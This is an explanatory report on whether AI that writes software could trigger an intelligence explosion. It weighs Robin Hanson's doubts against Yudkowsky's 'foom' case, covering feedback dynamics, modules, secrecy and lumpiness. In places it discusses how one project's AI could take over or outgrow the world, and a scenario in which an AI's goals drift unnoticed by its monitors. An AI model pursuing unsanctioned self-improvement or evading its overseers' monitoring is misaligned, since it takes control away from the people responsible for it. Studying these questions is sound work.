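# Could AI That Writes Software Set Off an Intelligence Explosion? Robin Hanson's Doubts and the Evidence

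## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so strongly that each round of improvement speeds up the next. Nobody has seen one. The idea dates from the early decades of computing, and people who take it seriously still disagree about whether it can happen, how far it would go, and where it would happen. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that AI may well speed up growth everywhere, but that no single project could become better at improving software than the rest of the world combined.

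### Good's argument

The name comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

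Good had described the process in 1959, before he named it, according to a timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The timeline also includes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Good mentions an objection from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely average intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

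Good says that the machine could design better machines, but not how much better or after how much work, and much of the later dispute concerns this omission. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that his argument also relies on repetition: a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Suppose that each AI does research 10 per cent faster than its predecessor, but that the next improvement takes 20 per cent more work to find. Then each round takes about 9 per cent longer than the one before, so the sequence slows down even though every AI is better than the one that built it.

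Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good by name in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, writing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the loop. Good's argument needs a further premise, and the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a candidate in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", as quoted in Cunningham's survey of the vocabulary, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is a claim about how research works, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle whether it is true.

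Good also starts with a machine that is already better than every human at everything, whereas most of the present argument is about weaker systems that do some parts of AI research well and other parts badly. He expected that before ultraintelligence, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership, which is a fair description of an AI company today.

### Three claims under one name

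Someone who expects an intelligence explosion usually believes three things: AI speeds up AI research, each speed-up leads to further ones, and all this happens inside one project, which leaves everyone else behind. Some of these could be true without the others.

Suppose researchers at a company that builds AI models get a tool that doubles their output. Progress then runs at twice the old pace. It keeps accelerating only if the resulting better models raise output again, by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Otherwise the pace stays at double or drifts back down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this with a "reproduction number", a term from the study of epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development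 cycle to the next if the number is above one and fade if it is below one. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below one, because a field may be very productive. The number can also pass one before anybody notices an acceleration. A fast year for AI is therefore weak evidence about whether the number is above one.

Feedback could also be strong without being local, as in the future Hanson describes. In a 2008 essay quoted in Cunningham's survey, he wrote that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double in a week to a month. He pictured a whole economy of firms that trade with and copy one another, with no single winner.

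One project might even pull ahead with no feedback at all. Hanson granted such a case in a 2011 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In this case, engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. The model is useless until they get it right, and then it works as well as a person. If computing were already cheap, the first team to succeed could make a great many copies at once, though Hanson thought that timing unlikely.

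A local intelligence explosion, or "foom", happens inside one project that starts small and soon outstrips the rest of the world. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. People measure its speed in different ways. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff that is fast by this test could still involve hundreds of companies, so it need not be local.

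Some economists use "intelligence explosion" more strictly. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They call the weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI is enough to accelerate progress even if outside inputs such as human labour or computing power do not grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The curve in the equations describes part of the real process, which something would eventually stop. Self-sustaining acceleration is the condition that matters here.

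### Recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement", often shortened to RSI, causes more trouble. Yudkowsky popularised it in the 2000s and may have coined it. By 2026 it had at least three meanings in common use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids RSI as a technical term, and two of the economists who wrote it complained in a 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that the different definitions had caused a lot of confusion.

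In the broadest sense, an intelligence explosion is any feedback loop in which AI helps make better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this definition, which includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. The programmer Simon Willison gives a similar everyday definition on his blog, "when AI systems help train their successors". Willison (2026) also noted that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had published a piece about RSI (recursive self-improvement) without expanding the abbreviation.

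Others use the term only for a runaway process. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert sets three conditions: the self-improvement loop must be closed, each model must bring bigger gains than the last, and the process must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks AI already helps a great deal with AI research, but he calls self-improvement "lossy" because he expects friction to prevent all three conditions from being met.

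Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The definition comes from its *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who add that "we are not there yet". In his own newsletter that June, Clark set this "maximalist" version beside a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

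Two companies in the same position could thus give opposite answers about whether they have achieved RSI. Full autonomy also does not guarantee runaway improvement, because AI could take over every research job at a company and each new idea could still be harder to find than the last. In this report, recursive self-improvement means any feedback, weak or strong, from what AI systems can do to how fast better ones appear. In that sense it has plainly begun, and the dispute is about how strong it is.

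### How developers build a model

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and learn from reward and punishment. Today's leading AI models fit that description reasonably well. Each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with at least billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write the code that sets up and trains the network. They also assemble enormous amounts of text, computer code and images for it to learn from, along with practice problems whose answers a program or a person can check.

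The training run comes next, and may use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the first stage, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats an enormous number of times. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The finished model's abilities are stored in the numbers rather than written by hand, and a company can copy the file that holds them onto as many chips as it has.

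Long before the final training run, researchers test ideas on small models. They might change the network's structure or its mix of training data, train a model each way, and compare the results. Most ideas fail. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (the code, the infrastructure, supervising the training) and research (which experiments to run, what the results mean, what to try next). Both are research labour, whether people or AI systems do the work. Nearly every step also uses compute, the amount of calculation available. Developers need it for experiments, for the final training run, and for running the finished model, including any copies they set to work on the next one.

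In 2011, Yudkowsky described the purest and fastest form of an intelligence explosion as an AI rewriting its own source code. Present-day models have little such code to rewrite. Better tools around a finished model can bring quick gains, but the larger ones mostly come from changing the data or the training method and then training a successor. The time needed for one full round of building a better AI with the current one is called the generation time, and experiments and training runs take up a good part of it.

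A developer can get more out of the process by adding hardware or improving the software. Hardware requires chips, buildings, electricity and a great deal of money, and each new chip adds only its own computing power. A software improvement, such as a better training method, works on every chip the developer already owns and costs almost nothing to copy.

The measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how much AI ability a given amount of compute yields. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text about 700-fold, so a run that once took a week would now take less than fifteen minutes. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would also look at what models can do with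 their training and at how the gains depend on the size of the training run.

Software is especially important in this debate because AIs that do research would themselves run on compute. Imagine a developer whose chips can run 10,000 copies of such an AI. A person or one of the copies finds a method that halves the compute each copy needs. Without any new hardware, the developer can now run 20,000 copies, all of which can look for the next method. This loop is the basis of what recent writers call a software intelligence explosion. It is less clear whether the loop could continue on a fixed stock of chips, since experiments need those chips too.

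### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and previously spent nine years in AI research. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on making self-improving AI safe. In 2008 they shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*.

They first debated there on 23 June 2008. Yudkowsky argued that evolution and human culture had produced ever better designs while the design process itself hardly changed, and that an AI able to redesign itself would break that pattern. Hanson answered the same day that past jumps in growth did not fit the theory. The main exchange came in November and December. One of Hanson's arguments began with UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools in private until it can suddenly emerge and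 dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The live debate took place on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger part of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Yudkowsky spoke for it. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario, in which a small team combines published ideas with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson spoke against the motion, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely such a local explosion was. Hanson thought the chance was small but worth some people's effort to guard against.

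Yudkowsky's institute published the collected debate as a book in 2013. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought a takeoff was more likely to last somewhere between minutes and years than decades, and that a single project might well end up in control. Hanson replied on his blog that year that the book assumed what he doubted, that one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate everyone else within weeks.

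At the time, both sides were arguing about machines that did not exist. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, although people still chose most of the goals. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated, from admittedly rough data, that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself but appeared to be getting stronger.

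## Hanson's argument that no single project can out-innovate the world at software

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom plots the ability of one AI project against two horizontal lines. The lower line marks what one adult can do with the usual technological aids, and the upper line marks what all of humanity can do together. The project soon passes both. Hanson's 2014 reply begins by pointing out that the lines are flat. The usual aids include all the software for sale anywhere, so he took the flat lines to suggest that nobody else's software improves much while the project is improving, and that the project shares none of its discoveries. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who defined both lines by present-day abilities. But a project that takes over the world has to beat the world as it is at that time, including everyone else's improvements, and Hanson could not see how a small project could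 do that.

His reasoning comes down to six premises:

1. Intelligence is skill at many different mental tasks, and it rests on a large number of modules, each good at something fairly specific.
2. Software innovation is itself a mental task of this broad kind.
3. A system that innovates much better than others therefore needs much better versions of thousands of modules.
4. The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to improve software.
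5. When better software makes it easier to produce more software, outsiders benefit nearly as much as the project does.
6. A project that keeps its discoveries secret gives up revenue and cuts itself off from other people's innovations.

Hanson concludes that a small project could not plausibly out-innovate everyone else combined, and that it could not outgrow the world without doing so. He says that expecting one project to invent superintelligence is like hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges one and brandishes it in the city square.

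### How fast the project would have to grow

Hanson wants his opponents to explain how a single project could grow fast enough to match the world's output. As an illustration, using figures that are not Hanson's, suppose a project starts with one hundred-thousandth of world output, or roughly a billion dollars a year. It must double about 16.6 times to match the world, since 2 to the power of 16.6 is about 100,000. To do that in eight weeks, it must double every 3.4 days. The world economy takes about 15 years to double, so the project has to grow about 1,600 times faster.

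The result depends heavily on the assumption of eight weeks. Hanson writes of weeks, but the takeoffs that Bostrom thought likely could last for years. Given two years, the same project must double every 44 days, which is about 125 times the world's pace. A project that already had one per cent of world output would need only 6.6 doublings, or one every 110 days, which is about 50 times the world's pace. No large organisation grows that fast for long, but 50 times is much less implausible than the 1,600 times required over eight weeks.

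The calculation also changes if the rest of the world speeds up. Suppose AI has already cut the world's doubling time to a month, which is within the range Hanson has forecast. The world then doubles almost twice in eight weeks, and the project has to double about 18.4 times to catch up, or once every three days. That is only ten times the world's pace, but the project still needs an advantage its rivals lack, and feedback that speeds up everyone does not provide one.

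Output is only a rough measure of power. Hanson allows for another route in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted as *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. On this route, the project becomes better than the rest of the world at some combination of innovating and stealing. The doubling sum does not rule this route out, because the project would not have to produce what it stole. But it would have to defeat everyone else's defences, which other people and their AIs would also be improving.

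### Many tasks, many modules

Hanson uses "module" to mean a part of a mind or program that does a fairly specific job. He thinks evolution gave the human brain many good modules and that most mental tasks use many of them at once. This is his answer to people who treat intelligence as a single quantity that an engineer could increase. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor g. Hanson points out that g would appear even if every module varied independently of the rest. Suppose two tests each use fifty modules and have twenty in common. Someone with good versions of those twenty will tend to do well on both tests, even though no general ingredient of intelligence is involved.

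In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that the more modules a system has, the less it gains overall from an improvement to any one of them. He expects the same of tools in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that most of the value in what people learn at school, at work or in a company lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones.

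Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because our brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet we dominate the planet. Hanson, drawing on research into human uniqueness, attributes this to culture. A person who grew up without it would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. Our ancestors got slightly better at watching one another, copying what they saw and controlling their hands and voices. At some point these improvements were enough, without a new brain architecture, for discoveries to accumulate from one generation to the next.

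This account supports his opponents' view more than he allows. A modest improvement crossed a threshold and growth took off, which is roughly what they expect of AI. Hanson can reply that culture needs a large population whose members learn from one another, so the human case suggests that a society is more likely to take off than a lone genius. But a single company could run a large population of AIs. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a big enough community of AIs, able to diversify and communicate, might advance faster through something like cultural evolution, though he added that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily.

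The bigger weakness in Hanson's argument is that a mind with many modules may not take many inventions to build. In the same conversation, Open Philanthropy suggested that a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to get better in many areas. The finished system could still be very complicated, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced the complexity. The language models of the 2020s are evidence for this view. They learned translation, chemistry and Python through one training process, without anyone writing a separate module for each, and a better process can improve many of their skills together. Developers still put a great deal of detailed work into data and practice problems, so it is debatable how much of the credit belongs to the general method.

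### Specialising in innovation

Hanson thinks improving software calls for as wide a range of modules as any other broad task. Software tends to break when its surroundings change, so programmers spend much of their effort on new modules that closely resemble old ones but work in a slightly different context. They try to avoid this through abstraction, writing code general enough to use in many places, but they usually find it hard. If most innovation is like this, there is no single skill of innovating for a machine to master, and it would need to know a good deal about each context.

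Hanson doubted in 2014 that a project could ignore most of those contexts and specialise in innovation itself, finding a better theory of learning and invention than anyone else has and then applying it to everything else. He was sceptical that anyone can usefully specialise very far in innovation or intelligence as such, or that much useful theory about them remains to be found. To be much better at learning, he wrote, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which a small project would find very hard.

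His reply depends on the view of modules that language models have put in doubt. It also overstates how broad a project's skills must be. To start a feedback loop, a project only has to be good at AI research, which is a much narrower job than improving all software, including hospital records and tax software. If a model that excels at AI research can train a successor with wider skills, the project can gain those skills at the end of the process. Hanson's point still has some force at that last step, because a system that is superb at AI research may know little about running a factory or winning a war, and it would have to get that knowledge from somewhere.

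He also argues that a single project could not make all the improvements needed. He guesses that a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules, and that improving so many is more than a project as large as those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could manage. As an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture, the general design of a system, do hugely better than another, and he found that getting many details right mattered more. *The Age of Em* adds that brains are like bacteria, cities and economies, in which having many capable details matters more than the overall plan.

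That passage gives fifteen reasons against a local explosion in one paragraph, with citations for several of them. Romeo Stevens, commenting on the excerpt, complained that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his flat assertions do, and Muehlhauser agreed. The "thousands" in the 2014 essay is likewise an estimate not based on a count.

Even if the number is right, a project's size need not limit it in the way Hanson assumed. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. AI systems that could do the same work could be copied and run in parallel, and GovAI expects this to add the equivalent of millions more researchers. A project with that workforce could attend to thousands of details at once. Hanson gave a partial reply in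 2014, when he noted that all software shares the advantages Bostrom listed for digital minds. Outsiders can run copies too, but they need the compute to do so and a model good enough to be worth copying.

### A world that is already trying

Hanson's argument about the world outside the project is economic, and he put it most fully to the writer Richard Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023). He argues that people already use code to improve code wherever they can, and code to improve warehouses, and people to improve both. Investors put money into whatever they can improve most cheaply until the easy gains are gone, so an extra dollar ends up earning about the same return everywhere, after adjusting for risk. Hanson gives the example of a hedge fund that buys shares in the companies with the smartest staff. He does not expect it to beat other funds, because share prices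 already reflect how smart the staff are. The growth we see is therefore about as fast as people know how to make it, and anyone who predicts a sudden leap has to say what everyone else has overlooked.

He also told Hanania that any ordinary corporation is a superintelligence of sorts. It can do far more than any individual, and it can improve itself, though not very fast. Some firms and cities outgrow others without taking over the world.

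The slow progress of corporations is limited evidence about an AI project, because an AI project could increase the number and speed of its workers. A corporation cannot copy its best engineer ten thousand times overnight, and reorganising it does not make its employees think faster.

Equal returns also apply only to opportunities that investors know of. They do not limit the size of an undiscovered one, and investors can be slow to see even an opportunity that some people are loudly promoting. Hanson could answer that large overlooked opportunities are rare, which is an empirical claim about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few big pieces.

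"The rest of the world" is also ambiguous. To lead in AI, a project would have to outpace only the few thousand people who do AI research, which is far easier than outpacing the billions who work in the whole economy. Those researchers do depend on chips, tools and ideas from many more people. The project would also still have to turn its lead in AI research into a lead in other areas before it could take over anything.

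### Sharing and secrecy

Hanson accepts that better software makes it easier to produce more software and can also speed up gains in hardware. But he objects that the benefit spreads to other teams. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it to fund its next project, and the buyers build on it. Most software teams use tools that many other teams also use.

Hanson finds the same pattern in history. He told Open Philanthropy that early humans could gain a decisive advantage over other species because those species could neither copy their innovations nor trade for them. Since then, rivals have usually been able to copy or trade. The pioneers of farming and industry gained a great deal, but other people copied them or sold them things they lacked. Europeans in the Industrial Revolution were better at producing innovations than other cultures, yet they needed to trade, and their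 innovations spread. As a modern example, Hanson cites Google, whose software advances gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He thinks one AI could get far ahead of everyone else only if it didn't need to trade or cooperate for anything.

J Storrs Hall, whose book *Beyond AI* argued against a takeoff led by one self-improving machine, predicted a feedback loop across the whole field in a comment on Muehlhauser's excerpt. He expected AI to first work in some mundane but effective way. People would notice and invest money and talent, and the faster results would attract more money, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris.

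The word "nearly" in Hanson's premise is doubtful. Outsiders can pay for an AI model's help with their work, but they may not get the newest model, and they do not get the method for building it. If the developer reserves its best system for its own researchers for six months, the feedback is stronger inside the project than outside. A six-month-old tool is almost as good as a new one when progress is slow, but it might be far out of date during a rapid acceleration. The premise is therefore least reliable in the case under dispute, where AI systems improve quickly.

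Hanson explains the drawback of secrecy most clearly by comparing firms with nations. A firm can do well with a small secret team that improves one of its products. A big nation that closed its borders to ideas would do itself great harm, because it depends on innovations in every trade and makes only a fraction of them. Hanson thinks a project that tries to build broad intelligence alone is like the nation. If the project sells nothing, it also has no income to fund its growth.

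But a company can keep secrets without isolating itself. It can sell answers from its model over the internet, keep the model and the training method to itself, and read whatever its competitors publish. The project Hanson argues against, which hides everything until it is ready to conquer the world, is closer to Bostrom's scenario than to how AI companies now do business.

### What Hanson accepts, and a forecast that failed

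Hanson makes this argument even though, as he says in the 2014 essay, he has always found it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at pretty much all mental tasks. In a March 2023 post, *AI Risk, Again*, he repeated his forecast of much faster growth. He wrote that a transition lasting about a decade would probably come in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, and that the economy would then double every few months or faster. He added that a further transition to still faster growth might follow within a year or two. He told Hanania that the machines of the distant future are unlikely to share our values, though he compared this with the way each human generation has drifted from the values of the one before.

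His forecasts about timing have also aged badly. In 2014 he guessed that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In a 2017 essay, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the online collection *Our Future*, he still put advanced AI several centuries away unless people learned to emulate brains first. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts he still estimated at least a century and perhaps many. He distrusted researchers who answered "50 years" when asked about AI in general. He preferred to ask people with long experience how far their own speciality had come in 20 years, and to project from that.

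Although AI does not yet match people at everything, it has progressed too quickly for this forecast of centuries to remain credible. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. By September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

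The failed forecast does not refute the six premises, because they contain no dates. Human-level AI could arrive quickly and still arrive in many firms at once. But the error casts some doubt on Hanson's reasoning about modules. He expected slow progress partly because he thought people had to find and refine a great many modules and were not very good at it. People turned out to have a faster way of getting skills into a machine, so it is less safe to assume that a much better innovator would need thousands of separate inventions. The error does not affect his points about copying, trade and secrecy.

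### What he changed after 2014

Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that recent progress in programs that play the board game Go confirmed his side of their debate. Hanson disagreed in a post that shifted the argument from brains to records of innovation. He wrote that a Go program does one thing, and that it is not unusual for a small team to make a large gain in a narrow product. A near-human-level AI, he argued, would need competence across almost every mental task that matters to an economy, a range closer to a nation's than a firm's. If its software followed the usual pattern in scope, cost, value, team size and sharing, a great many teams across many firms would build it, and none would be far ahead.

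Hanson argued that anyone who expects a local explosion has to believe that the decisive AI software will break this pattern, perhaps because it depends more on mathematics and basic theory. He invited his opponents to compile a dataset of software projects and show that some group of AI programs yields broader and more sudden gains than the rest. The challenge was fair, and because nobody can count the modules in a mind, it made his position easier to test than the 2014 essay had.

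In 2019 he gave AI Impacts more examples of what would shift his view, including a big innovation that greatly improved a system's performance and evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He conceded that AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, was a lump, but thought it no larger than other lumps in the 70 years of computing.

Three years later, Hanson took up the harder case of language models in *Foom update* (2022), which *Our Future* reprints in full. He acknowledged that systems with relatively simple architectures and very large datasets performed impressively on a very wide range of tasks. He also granted that architecture seemed to affect performance substantially, though not obviously more than in most earlier AI systems. This is his clearest concession on a point he had treated as nearly settled in 2014. It did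 not change his conclusion, because the best systems were not much better than the second and third best and had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". He called the evidence weak, since he still thought advanced AI was far off. His remark about self-improvement was reasonable in May 2022 but is now out of date.

By 2023 Hanson was arguing mainly that a local explosion requires rare conditions. In *AI Risk, Again* he wrote that one small venture must stumble on an extremely potent innovation and stop others from using it while it grows. The resulting system must be far smarter in nearly every important area and must also manage the enormous internal coordination problems that come with its new size. A month later, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one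 project keeps secret for long are each quite rare, and that a technology with all three features is rarer still.

That last step is true by logic, but it doesn't show how unlikely the combination is. If each feature had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three together would be one in a thousand. But they are probably not independent, because a company that makes a large and broadly useful discovery has more reason than usual to keep it secret, and more money to spend on doing so.

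Neither of the probabilities attributed to Hanson is an estimate for a local explosion as such. The essay's figure, "much less than one percent", is for a story in which the AI also becomes an agent whose goals change radically, while owners who test and monitor it heavily fail to notice. The figure Hanania reports, below 1 per cent, is for a fast takeoff that ends the world. A local explosion that left its owners in charge, or that ended well, would fall outside both.

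Four days after publishing *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson added a note on the suggestion that a model like ChatGPT might reach human performance with enough data and hardware. He replied that this would not be enough for a local explosion. Even to attempt one, the system would need to be highly competent at designing and testing alternative AI architectures, and it might still fail. AI systems were far from that level of competence in March 2023, but those at Anthropic and OpenAI now do a growing share of this work, so the case against a local explosion depends more on his claims about rivals, sharing and secrecy. From mid-September to late October 2026, Hanson's blog posts were mostly about morality and cultural drift, and the only one with AI in its title was "Don't Other AIs".

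## Whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones

Every field has a few large innovations and many small ones, and its progress is lumpier the more of the total gain comes from the large ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, written about a decade after the 2008 debate, Hanson calls unusual lumpiness the main reason he knows of for expecting a local explosion. A team that finds one very big improvement might jump far ahead of its rivals, but finding one of ten thousand small improvements would leave it roughly level with them.

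Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the big improvements would be in a thinking system's architecture or in its content, the many specific skills and facts it holds. In a language model, the architecture is the layout of the network, and nearly all its information about French verbs or tax law is content. Yudkowsky expected most progress to come from a few deep insights into architecture, while Hanson expected most of the value to lie in content, which he thought would accumulate slowly.

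Content can also arrive all at once. Hanson's example is a brain scan, which is useless until engineers get it right. In the transcript of the live debate, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011), he compares this to decoding a signal from aliens, who then tell us their technological secrets. But a local explosion doesn't strictly need large, sudden advances. A reader commenting on Hanson's summary of the debate, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), pointed out that the first AI to surpass the best human researcher might have ten or a hundred times as many ideas a week. Its owner could then pull ahead on small insights alone.

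### Yudkowsky's case

Hanson fairly summarized the scenario he opposed. In it, many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remain undiscovered, and ordinary human brains cannot use them. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it. The AI searches for further insights better than all the teams that share their results, and it rebuilds itself around each one it finds. Eventually it becomes so good at thinking in general that within a few weeks it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world.

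Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control, but only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

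Yudkowsky's k plays the role of the reproduction number for AI progress, and the reactor shows that delay matters too. If k is slightly above one, AI progress looks like an economy that grows faster and faster, a view he attributes to Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a k far above one with short delays. An AI would have to wait years if its next improvement needed a new chip factory, but not if it could rewrite its own algorithms or rent existing computers. He noted that an investment returning 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than one returning 100-fold in a year. Compounded over a year, the hourly return comes to more than 6,000-fold.

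His main evidence for large returns is human evolution. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If better brains had become much harder to find, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Natural selection produced these improvements even though it is inefficient. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading, and it takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. The improvements also didn't require an enormous increase in brain size, since our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

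Yudkowsky then imagines the same climb with a designer that gets smarter at every step. Progress should accelerate unless the designer starts out too weak to make any. He therefore expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve very quickly, with little in between.

The fossil dates are weak support, because nobody has a scale for how much cleverer each species was than the one before. Yudkowsky concedes this difficulty and adds a better argument. He argues that if intelligence had yielded diminishing returns, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, but humans are far ahead. Poison does show the pattern he would expect from diminishing returns, since many species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

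Yudkowsky also thought that humanity was a weaker competitor than it looks. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently, so an AI might out-think humanity with far less than its total brainpower. But the team also played much better than its best members could have played alone, which gives Hanson's view some support.

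### Six reasons and six replies

At the live debate, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered, and Hanson answered them in his summary. The audience vote shifted little, from 45 to 40 in Yudkowsky's favour beforehand to 33 to 32 in Hanson's favour afterwards.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. | People of similar ability tend to marry, skills support one another, and brains may differ in some general chemical resource. None of this requires clever people to have a different architecture. |
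| Human reasoning fails in many specific ways. | Any mind trades accuracy against speed and cost, and the failures may do little harm in ordinary choices. |
| Humans came to dominate chimpanzees. | Humans accumulated culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it. Chimpanzees could not copy it. |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. | Neither can people with low IQs, and we have no reason to think their brains lack some special architecture. Besides, most animals refuse to take orders. |
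| The invention of science sped up many different fields. | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, and no change in the brain. |
| Researchers who aim at general AI work on architecture and share little content. | They are a small group. Most AI researchers collect small insights, and universities discourage the large team projects needed to combine a lot of content. |

The comparison with chimpanzees matters most. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on nearly all the facts about it, but disagree about how much of humans' advantage comes from better brains and how much from the knowledge that people pass on. Yudkowsky replied that the two work together: even if chimpanzees could transmit skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He took seriously the idea that accumulating knowledge was a one-time gain, which an AI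 could not repeat. But he doubted that a species as young as ours, which cannot copy its minds or transfer whole skills, has already collected 99 per cent of that gain. Comparing species cannot separate the effects of brains and culture, because no known species has one at our level without the other.

Yudkowsky did better in the exchange about scientists. When he asked why people cannot raise chimpanzees to do science, Hanson said that most animals cannot live and work in human society, and that many laboratory jobs need little intelligence. That explains why laboratories don't employ chimpanzees as assistants, but not why a tame chimpanzee would discover nothing. Hanson's point about people with low IQs is stronger, because it shows that brains of the same general design can differ enormously in scientific output. But it also helps Yudkowsky, because if modest differences between brains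 have such large effects, a modest improvement to an AI might too.

The disagreement about reasoning failures is factual, since psychologists could in principle measure how much such errors harm people in real life. The answer would show how much minds could improve, but not whether the improvements come in large pieces. What AI researchers work on is also a factual question, and the answer has changed since 2011. The field now shares one main architecture and puts great effort into content. The argument about science depends on interpretation. The scientific method was a large and very general advance in how people think, as Yudkowsky says, but it spread between ordinary brains, which is the opposite of what his scenario requires.

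### Hanson's reasons to expect small insights

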